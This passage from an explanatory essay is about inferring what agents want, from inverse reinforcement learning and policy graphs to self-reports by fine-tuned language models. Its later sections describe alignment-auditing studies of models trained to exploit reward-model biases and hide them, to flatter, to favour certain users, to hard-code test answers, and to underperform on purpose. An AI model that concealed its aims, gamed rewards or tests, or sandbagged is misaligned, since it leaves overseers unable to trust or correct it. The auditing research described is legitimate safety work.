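A preference for simplicity lets the observer rule out needlessly complicated explanations, such as that the car wants safety on weekdays and danger on Sundays but plans backwards on Sundays. The observer still can't use it to determine whether the car generally plans forwards or backwards.

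### Assumptions that restore an answer

The worked update seemed to reveal the car's preference because its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 were based on an assumption about the planner, that a car usually does what suits its preferences. An observer who believed that cars usually do the opposite would swap them, and the same manoeuvre would lower her belief that the car is defensive from 0.5 to 0.1.

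If she thought forward and backward planning equally likely, she would learn nothing about the car's preference from the manoeuvre. She would assign probability 0.45 each to a defensive car that plans forwards and an aggressive one that plans backwards. More examples of the same kind would raise both probabilities equally.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that break such ties *normative assumptions*, because they are about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply them. Their paper mentions several that researchers have used or might use:

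| Assumption | What it makes possible | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | Enough different situations determine the reward, apart from its units and zero point | Every error looks like a preference |
| The agent makes random errors, but better acts are more likely | The inference survives occasional slips | An error that the agent repeats looks like a preference |
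| The agent has a particular bias, such as short-sightedness | The observer can infer the bias and the preferences together | The agent may have other biases |
| The parts of the agent's program mean what their names suggest | The observer can look inside to see what the agent is estimating and why | The names may be misleading |

The first assumption is true of the car because Huang and colleagues programmed it to take the best drive. That is a good reason to apply inverse reinforcement learning to machines whose planner is known. One precise form of the second assumption is that the probability of a drive rises exponentially with its reward. This allows for a car that occasionally brakes for no reason. But if a car always overestimated the speed of other vehicles, an observer using this assumption would keep wrongly concluding that it likes to brake.

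Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the last assumption with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing as if he has that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Someone who could read her program would see whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when it expected to win or to lose. But this only works if the variable labelled "cards" really refers to the cards.

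People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Such assumptions also explain why Malle's observers could so easily find reasons for a stranger's behaviour. But agreement between observers does not make their assumptions correct, especially when they apply them to a machine.

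### Policy graphs

The policy graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, which score a proposed desire against recorded behaviour, make an assumption of their own. Their test case is a video game in which two agents cook onion soup and deliver it. For a desire $d$, such as delivering soup, they add up the probabilities of all the routes by which the agent might get from its present state $s$ to fulfilling it:

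$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\text{routes}} P(\text{route}) \times P(\text{the agent then does what fulfils } d).$$

They attribute an intention to the agent if this number reaches a threshold that the user sets. A high threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

In one recorded state, an agent stands at a finished pot with an empty dish. The graph gives a probability of 0.82 that the agent will deliver soup, so it can answer the question "what do you intend to do?" When asked how, it lists the steps: take the soup, move right, move down and hand the soup over. When asked why the agent takes the soup, it answers that taking it will almost certainly raise the probability of a delivery, and gives the increase as 0.01.

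That last answer understates the importance of picking up the soup, which the agent must do before delivering it. The increase is tiny because, according to the graph, the agent was already likely to pick it up. The more reliably an agent takes a necessary step, the more this kind of answer understates the step's importance.

The method also equates what an agent wants with what it is likely to achieve. It would attribute no intention to an agent that keeps trying to deliver soup but always drops it, and it would credit the reversed agent with wanting whatever it brings about. In one kitchen, an agent trained to work with people never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the three desires the researchers had proposed. They call its behaviour there unexplainable, but a person might have said it was trying and failing.

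Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that a policy graph cannot properly answer "why did you not do something else?" If the agent rarely or never took the other action in that state, there are few or no records of what happens after it.

### Asking a simulator

A simulator can supply the missing records. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, connect one to a language model in a system called AXIS. A user asks why a vehicle did something, and the language model investigates by putting four kinds of request to the simulator:

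| Request | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| *add* | Puts another vehicle on the road, with a given start and goal |
| *remove* | Runs the scene again without a certain vehicle |
| *whatif* | Makes a vehicle do something different from a certain moment |
| *what* | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a certain moment |

After each result, the language model drafts an explanation and decides whether to continue, for up to ten rounds. It then writes a final explanation from everything it has found. On average, it stopped after about five rounds.

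In one scene, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the user's car and slows down to turn right, and the user's car moves to the left lane. When AXIS simulates the scene without the other vehicle, the car stays in its lane. When AXIS keeps the other vehicle and makes the car stay in its lane, the drive is slower and less safe. The final explanation is that the car changed lanes because the other vehicle was about to hold it up. Without the simulator, the same language model's explanation was that the other vehicle had created space by moving ahead.

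The design follows a psychological theory of why people single out one cause among many. According to the theory, people imagine similar situations and choose the factor most consistently associated with the event. If a drunk driver hits a tree, they blame the drinking, because the driver would probably have crashed even if that tree had not been there.

AXIS has more information than an observer on the pavement. Its simulator has to reproduce how every vehicle would react, so it must already contain a good model of their decisions. The simulator also reports the rewards the car would receive, broken down into parts where possible. A user can therefore learn from AXIS what the car was trading off, but AXIS did not infer this from the car's behaviour.

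### Results on predicting goals

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes, with up to three questions about each. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations in place of human users. It rated how satisfying they were, using questions about satisfaction, completeness, detail and trustworthiness. It also had to use the explanation to predict which of four possible goals the car had, so guessing would give 25% (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

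| Language model | Satisfaction (1 to 5), without and with the simulator | Share of goals predicted, without and with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86, 2.50 | 0.59, 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69, 3.49 | 0.50, 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81, 2.36 | 0.45, 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.19, 3.15 | 0.55, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33, 3.37 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The 23% improvement in predicting goals reported for four models is relative. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%. The published accuracies are consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's gain amounts to about three more correct answers. The standard errors are around 0.1, so each gain is uncertain on its own, but it is mildly encouraging that all four models improved.

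Without an explanation, the judge predicted 56% of the goals correctly. The average was 52% with explanations written without the simulator and 66% with those written using it, about 10 percentage points better than with no explanation. Predictions of the car's next action improved less, from 53% without an explanation to an average of 57% with AXIS, and three of the five models did worse with the simulator than without it.

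The judge also rated each explanation's correctness by comparing it with an expert's. AXIS raised this rating for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points out of 5. But the published results use the explanation from the round the judge rated highest for satisfaction and correctness combined. A user on the road has no expert's explanation to help choose the best round, so the improvement in correctness would probably be smaller in practice.

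AXIS did worst when a vehicle behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules of the road, so they never ran a simulation in which a vehicle acts irrationally, which would have exposed that assumption.

A language model is also a questionable substitute for a human observer. In a survey in the collection edited by Alon and colleagues, Hieu Minh Nguyen found that such models matched people on some standard tests of theory of mind but often failed slightly changed versions of them. Gyevnár and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with people.

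### Why predicting the goal is the stricter test

The simulator lowered satisfaction ratings for three of the five models' explanations, but those explanations led to better predictions of the car's goal. If Gyevnár and colleagues had measured only satisfaction, they would have concluded that the simulator made these explanations worse. They read the judge's reasoning and found that it often gave low ratings because an explanation lacked exact times or distances, which people may not want.

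In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings of this kind measure only what users think of an explanation, and that small changes in wording can affect them. They propose goal prediction as one of several tests of whether an explanation is useful. Experimenters write several reward functions that don't overlap, train an agent on each, and describe each goal in plain words. A person then sees one of the agents in some situation, reads the explanation, and picks the agent's goal from the list.

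A fluent or flattering explanation can satisfy an observer even if it is false. Goal prediction, like the prediction test that Langley and colleagues proposed, is harder to pass with a false explanation, because such an explanation will usually lead the observer to choose the wrong goal from the list.

Asking people to predict an agent's goal can reveal a mistake that asking them to predict its actions would miss. A passenger who believes that her careful car wants to crash, but always does the opposite of what it wants, will predict its every move correctly and still get its goal wrong. Experimenters can make the test harder by including goals that no sensible agent would have. Gyevnar and Towers, for example, describe a soldier in a small computer game who may be trying to protect a villager, to kill skeletons and nothing else, or to die as soon as possible. Someone who assumes that the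 soldier wants what she would want in his place will do badly if he is trying to die.

The test has practical limits. It excludes the most direct explanations, those that state the goal outright, because they would give away the answer. People may also guess the goal from the situation, as Claude 3.5 often did, so a fair test needs a comparison group that sees no explanations. The correct answer has to come from the experimenters, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the agent's behaviour could never settle it. The experimenters know which reward they trained the agent on, but the agent may have learned to pursue something slightly different.

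## Language models with preferences known only to the experimenters

An experimenter who trains an agent knows what she tried to make it want, but not exactly what it learned. With language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, she can get close to knowing both. She picks a preference, *fine-tunes* the model on it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), and measures how it chooses in new cases. When someone who doesn't know the preference explains the model's behaviour, or the model itself does, she can check whether the explanation is right. Malle's coders could sort people's reasons into kinds, but they couldn't check whether those reasons were right.

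### Asking the model for its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between two condos, Thor between two refrigerators, and so on. A character's options differed on the same five attributes every time, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The character took the option with the higher total

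$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on it, converted to a common scale. With invented numbers, one of Macbeth's choices might look like this:

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Walkability | +20 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Natural light | +50 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
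| Quiet | −10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 36 | 47 |

Macbeth takes condo B because he dislikes high ceilings. B's quietness counts slightly against it, but an observer would probably say that he wanted peace and quiet, since B is much quieter than the other condo.

The models saw 50 choices by each character and never saw a weight. The researchers then took three steps:

1. They had each model make 50 new choices per character, and used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights that these choices implied.
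2. They asked the model to imagine ten further choices per character and to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without giving the decision. They averaged the ten answers.
3. They compared the stated weights with the estimated ones.

The comparison in the third step is with the weights the model actually used. If it had learned a slightly different preference from the intended one, a correct report would describe what it had learned. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

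| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Stated weights and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights stated by the original model, before fine-tuning, and weights used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Stated weights and weights used, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights used. That is far better than nothing, but the stated weight for any one attribute could easily mislead an observer. The correlation would also stay the same if a model added 30 to every weight it stated, although this would turn some dislikes into likes. However, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, so the true match may be somewhat closer than the measured one.

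### Ruling out a good guess

A model could guess the right weights from common sense, without knowing anything about itself, because most people like large condos. Plunkett and colleagues guarded against this by drawing the weights at random, so that Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. But fine-tuning might have changed the models only partly, leaving some ordinary tastes that common sense could guess. The third row of the table is a check on this possibility. The original models had the same common sense and answered the same questions, but their answers were almost unrelated to the weights in use.

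The model made its choices and stated its weights in separate conversations, so it could not have worked out the weights by looking back at its choices the way an observer would.

The experiment does not show how the models were able to describe their preferences. They may have some access to the process that makes their choices, or training them to choose in a certain way may also have trained them to describe themselves accordingly. The difference does not matter to an observer who only wants a correct answer. But if choosing and describing are separate habits, later training could change how a model chooses without changing how it describes itself, and the model would then report a preference it no longer had.

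The models reported the weights more accurately after further training. The researchers fine-tuned them on correct statements of the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results, which are in the last row of the table. The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. The models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using only their general knowledge. The correlation between stated and used weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the weights were no longer random. If a model uses common sense both to choose Jean Valjean's cereal and to describe his tastes, its stated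 weights will match its used weights fairly well even if it has no access to how it chose.

All of these preferences belonged to characters that the models were playing. A separate question is whether a model can report what it prefers when it isn't playing a character, and those reports are harder to check.

### A preference the model learned to hide

Nothing in their training discouraged these models from stating their weights. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead trained a model to pursue an aim and not to reveal it. Teams of investigators then had to find out what the aim was.

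*Diff Mining* (2026) describes an experiment involving *reward models*, which are programs that score a language model's responses during training. The language model learns to give responses that score well, so it may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. The experimenters gave a language model 52 false beliefs about how reward models score responses, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The language model learned to exploit these supposed biases, and further training taught it to hide them.

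Anthropic has since released an open copy of this model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the copy was trained on invented documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, along with a method that steers a model away from disclosing its aim. It also picked up at least one bias that its training had not directly instilled, which fits a general aim of pleasing reward models better than a list of separate habits.

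The model's individual habits are easy to see, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. But an observer could attribute this to a taste for chocolate, a mistake, or a strange cookbook in the training data. To find the model's aim, she has to notice that the chocolate is connected to other oddities, such as the model's habits when it writes code in certain programming languages, and work out what they have in common.

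*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three found the hidden objective. Four attempts are too few to separate the effect of a team's access from that of its skill. The game is also hard to repeat, because people who have played it know the answer.

AI agents can play this auditing game any number of times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, examine its internal activity and analyse its training data found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and their findings were pooled. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents.

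The tools that mattered most examined a model's internal activity and searched the training data by meaning. In one example, the agent found a sign inside a model that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Conversation may be enough to test such an idea, but the agent first needs a reason to suspect it.

### Which kind of access helps

Sheshadri and colleagues compared kinds of access on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses after each investigation. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten described the true behaviour.

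| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Replies that the model had to continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Replies given while a change to its internal activity pushed the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

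For the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary conversation.

Tools for examining internal activity helped a little on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made the investigator slightly worse on the models trained most strongly to conceal. Two differences between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier game. Flattery shows up in ordinary replies, so an investigator can find it without knowing any deeper aim. Also, none of these tools searched the training data, which had been important in finding the hidden objective in the earlier game.

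One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and to treat everyone else normally. In ordinary conversation the investigator rarely discovered this, presumably because it had no reason to say where it worked. Looking inside the model didn't help either. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with weaker training in concealment. Similarly, the person watching the delivery robot by the lift could discover its reason by changing the right thing, but she first has to think of what to change.

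Investigators often failed to use even good evidence. One model became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. Summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook the enthusiasm for flattery. In another case, internal activity pointed to programming competitions. The model's hidden behaviour was to write the expected test answers into the code when a problem was impossible and present this as a solution. The investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for this behaviour.

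### Training a model to confess

Shenoy and colleagues went back to asking the model, but first trained it to answer. They made hundreds of copies of one language model and gave each a known behaviour. They then trained a single *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that can be attached to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. Finally, they attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it.

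With this adapter as a tool, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts on the AuditBench models, compared with 53% for the next best method in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for plain text continuation, which would reduce the adapter's lead from six percentage points to one.

Across 100 general questions, the copy of Anthropic's hidden-objective model admitted only 2 of its 52 supposed biases without the adapter and 16 with it. It never said that it was trying to score well with reward models. Like a coffee-buying agent that says "I preferred the kitchen" without mentioning the price or the walk, it named things it favours but not the aim they served. An observer who heard all 16 would understand the model much better, but would still have to work out that aim herself.

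She would also have to allow for false confessions. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that deliberately underperform. With the adapter attached, 33% of their responses mentioned underperforming in some form. So did 15.8% of responses from comparable models without this behaviour. If half of the models under investigation underperform, one such statement raises the probability that the model making it is among them to

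$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.33}{0.5 \times 0.33 + 0.5 \times 0.158} \approx 0.68.$$

If only one model in ten underperforms, the same statement raises the probability from 0.10 to just 0.19. A confession is then weak evidence that the model underperforms, but still a reason to test it.

Two other 2026 studies used the hidden-objective model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second, honest persona that can draw on the main model's internal states without affecting its behaviour. It detected exploitation of reward-model biases with 96% accuracy, compared with a reported baseline near zero, and could identify which bias was involved. The baseline is so low because the model had been trained never to admit exploiting these biases. Recognising that a response exploits a bias is also easier than discovering such an aim without knowing what to look for.

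*Diff Mining* compares a model's next-word predictions before and after fine-tuning and lists the words that reveal the change, without asking the model any questions. Its list included "iron" and "Aluminum", which match a supposed bias about chemical elements. The list gives an investigator topics to ask about, but she still has to find out what the model does with them and why.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

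Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike the drinks robot's log, which recorded what its program did, including when it found the fridge empty, this reasoning is more text that the model has produced. It may omit what actually determined the model's choice. Plunkett and colleagues cite evidence of this from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues.

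Such studies usually test whether a model mentions the main influences on its answer without being asked. The experiment with Macbeth's condos tested whether a model can report them on request. A model could do well on the second test and badly on the first, just as a person may give the real reason for a decision only when asked directly.

The audits of 2026 also suggest that a model can have information about its hidden behaviour without admitting to it. Sheshadri and colleagues' models often admitted their hidden behaviour readily before they were trained to conceal it. After that training, they admitted it far less often but still showed it. The extra biases that the hidden-objective model admitted with an adapter support the same conclusion. In a further experiment, Shenoy and colleagues reduced the adapter to a very simple change to one layer of a smaller model, and it kept about 69%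 of the full adapter's performance. Such a small change is unlikely to have taught the model much about itself, which suggests that the information was already there.

These were answers to questions, not reasoning the models wrote while making a choice. They still give reason to be cautious about such reasoning, since a model may leave out a factor it can state in other circumstances. Plunkett and colleagues note that one possible fix, training models directly on their written reasoning, is widely considered unsafe for the most advanced models because it could encourage them to deceive. They suggest training models to describe their own processes more accurately instead.

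Outside such experiments, investigators have no known preferences against which to check their explanations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports on a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, responded by calling for investigations into what "motives" drive such misbehaviour and how training and deployment give rise to them.

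### Explaining a reward model by editing what it reads

A typical reward model cannot explain itself, because it outputs only a score. It still has preferences in the sense used so far, since it ranks one response above another. It learned these preferences, which nobody wrote down, from many pairs of responses in which the better one was labelled.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a separate language model to explain these rankings. It receives a question and two responses, and knows which one scored higher. It then proposes specific features that might account for the difference, such as setting out a solution in ordered steps. Each proposal undergoes two tests:

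1. A language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, or strengthens it there, and changes as little else as possible. The score should go up.
2. It removes the feature from the higher-scoring response, or weakens it there. The score should go down.

In symbols, $y^L$ and $y^H$ are the lower- and higher-scoring responses, $m$ is the feature and $r$ is the score. A proposal passes both tests if

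$$r(y^L_{+m}) > r(y^L) \quad \text{and} \quad r(y^H_{-m}) < r(y^H).$$

A feature could easily pass either test alone without mattering. Clumsy edits, for instance, might lower every score, and then any feature would pass the second test. But they would also make the first test harder to pass, so a feature that passes both is more likely to matter.

The results then serve as feedback. Proposals that passed both tests become examples of good explanations, others become examples of bad ones, and further training makes the explainer favour the good ones. For one reward model, with a small explainer called Qwen3-4B, the proportions that passed were:

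| Source of the explanation | Adding it raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer before the feedback | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer after the feedback | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The feedback clearly helped for all three reward models studied. GPT-4o's explanations were presumably fluent, but nearly two-thirds failed at least one test, compared with just over half of RewardExplainer's.

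He and colleagues also checked whether an explanation predicts which response the reward model had preferred. After the feedback, explanations did so 92% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. This result deserves less weight than those of the editing tests, because an explainer that already has access to the winner may pass by describing any feature that stands out, whether or not that feature affected the score.

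The experimenters invented the 52 biases in the auditing game, but RewardExplainer found six suspected real ones in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They include biases towards padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back to her, and a more assertive tone, as when "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

If these explanations are right, training the reward model to ignore such features should make it harder to fool. The researchers added the features to the worse response in pairs from an existing collection, checked that it was still worse, and trained the reward model on the result. Its score on a benchmark of attempts to game reward models rose from 70.2 to 78.7. But the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so only 2.5 of the 8.5 points can be credited to the explanations. For the other two reward models,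 the advantages over ordinary data were 3.1 and 0.4 points.

### Whether narrow training makes preferences easier to report

Macbeth's preference about ceilings came from 50 examples written to teach it. A preference acquired in ordinary training has no such clear source and might be much harder for the model to report. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this worry about their own models, because fine-tuning on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internal workings, which may make that behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. Anthropic likewise warns that artificial behaviours may not be representative of real ones.

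Some of the results support the objection. The AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to investigate than those that had learned it from examples. A model trained on a description of itself may only have to repeat the description. (The models of Plunkett and colleagues learned from choices alone, so this cannot explain their success.)

Shenoy and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They normally train the adapter on copies of an original model, then use it to examine behaviour added to the original later. This time they added the behaviour first, so the original model had it throughout the adapter's training. The rate at which the model reported the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Without an adapter, the rate had been zero. The test covered only two behaviours, and both still came from narrow training. Preferences from ordinary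 training could be even harder to report.

Behaviour that nobody intended is a better test. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a website where people share them. Many had been fine-tuned for purposes unrelated to safety, but such training can have side effects, such as making a model readier to help with harmful requests. The researchers gave each model 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories, and another language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. With $e_c(M)$ for a model's average score in category $c$, $M_0$ for the original model and $M_i$ for the fine-tuned one, the side effect is

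$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0).$$

They then trained adapters to make the models describe these changes in words. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and categories not included in the training. A new adapter design that handles the original model's activity and the changes from fine-tuning separately generally did better than the older one.

So a model can report some things that nobody deliberately taught it. But the question in this study names the category, such as cybercrime, and the model has to say whether it has become safer or riskier there. This is much easier than discovering an unknown preference. The answer also describes how the model's behaviour changed without explaining why.

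The results on Jean Valjean's cereal are mild evidence against the objection. Before GPT-4o practised reporting, the correlation between its reports and its actual preferences was 0.46 for preferences it already had and 0.54 for those from fine-tuning. After practice, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.74. If narrow training made preferences far easier to report, the gaps should be wider. However, common sense may have raised the correlations for the preferences it already had.

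When a model's preferences come from ordinary training, an observer has neither an intended answer nor an earlier model for comparison. She can still estimate the weights from many choices, as the researchers did with the cereal, and check whether the model's own account matches them. The estimate assumes that the model chooses by adding up weighted attributes and makes no systematic mistakes. As with the driving agent, the model's behaviour alone cannot confirm this assumption.
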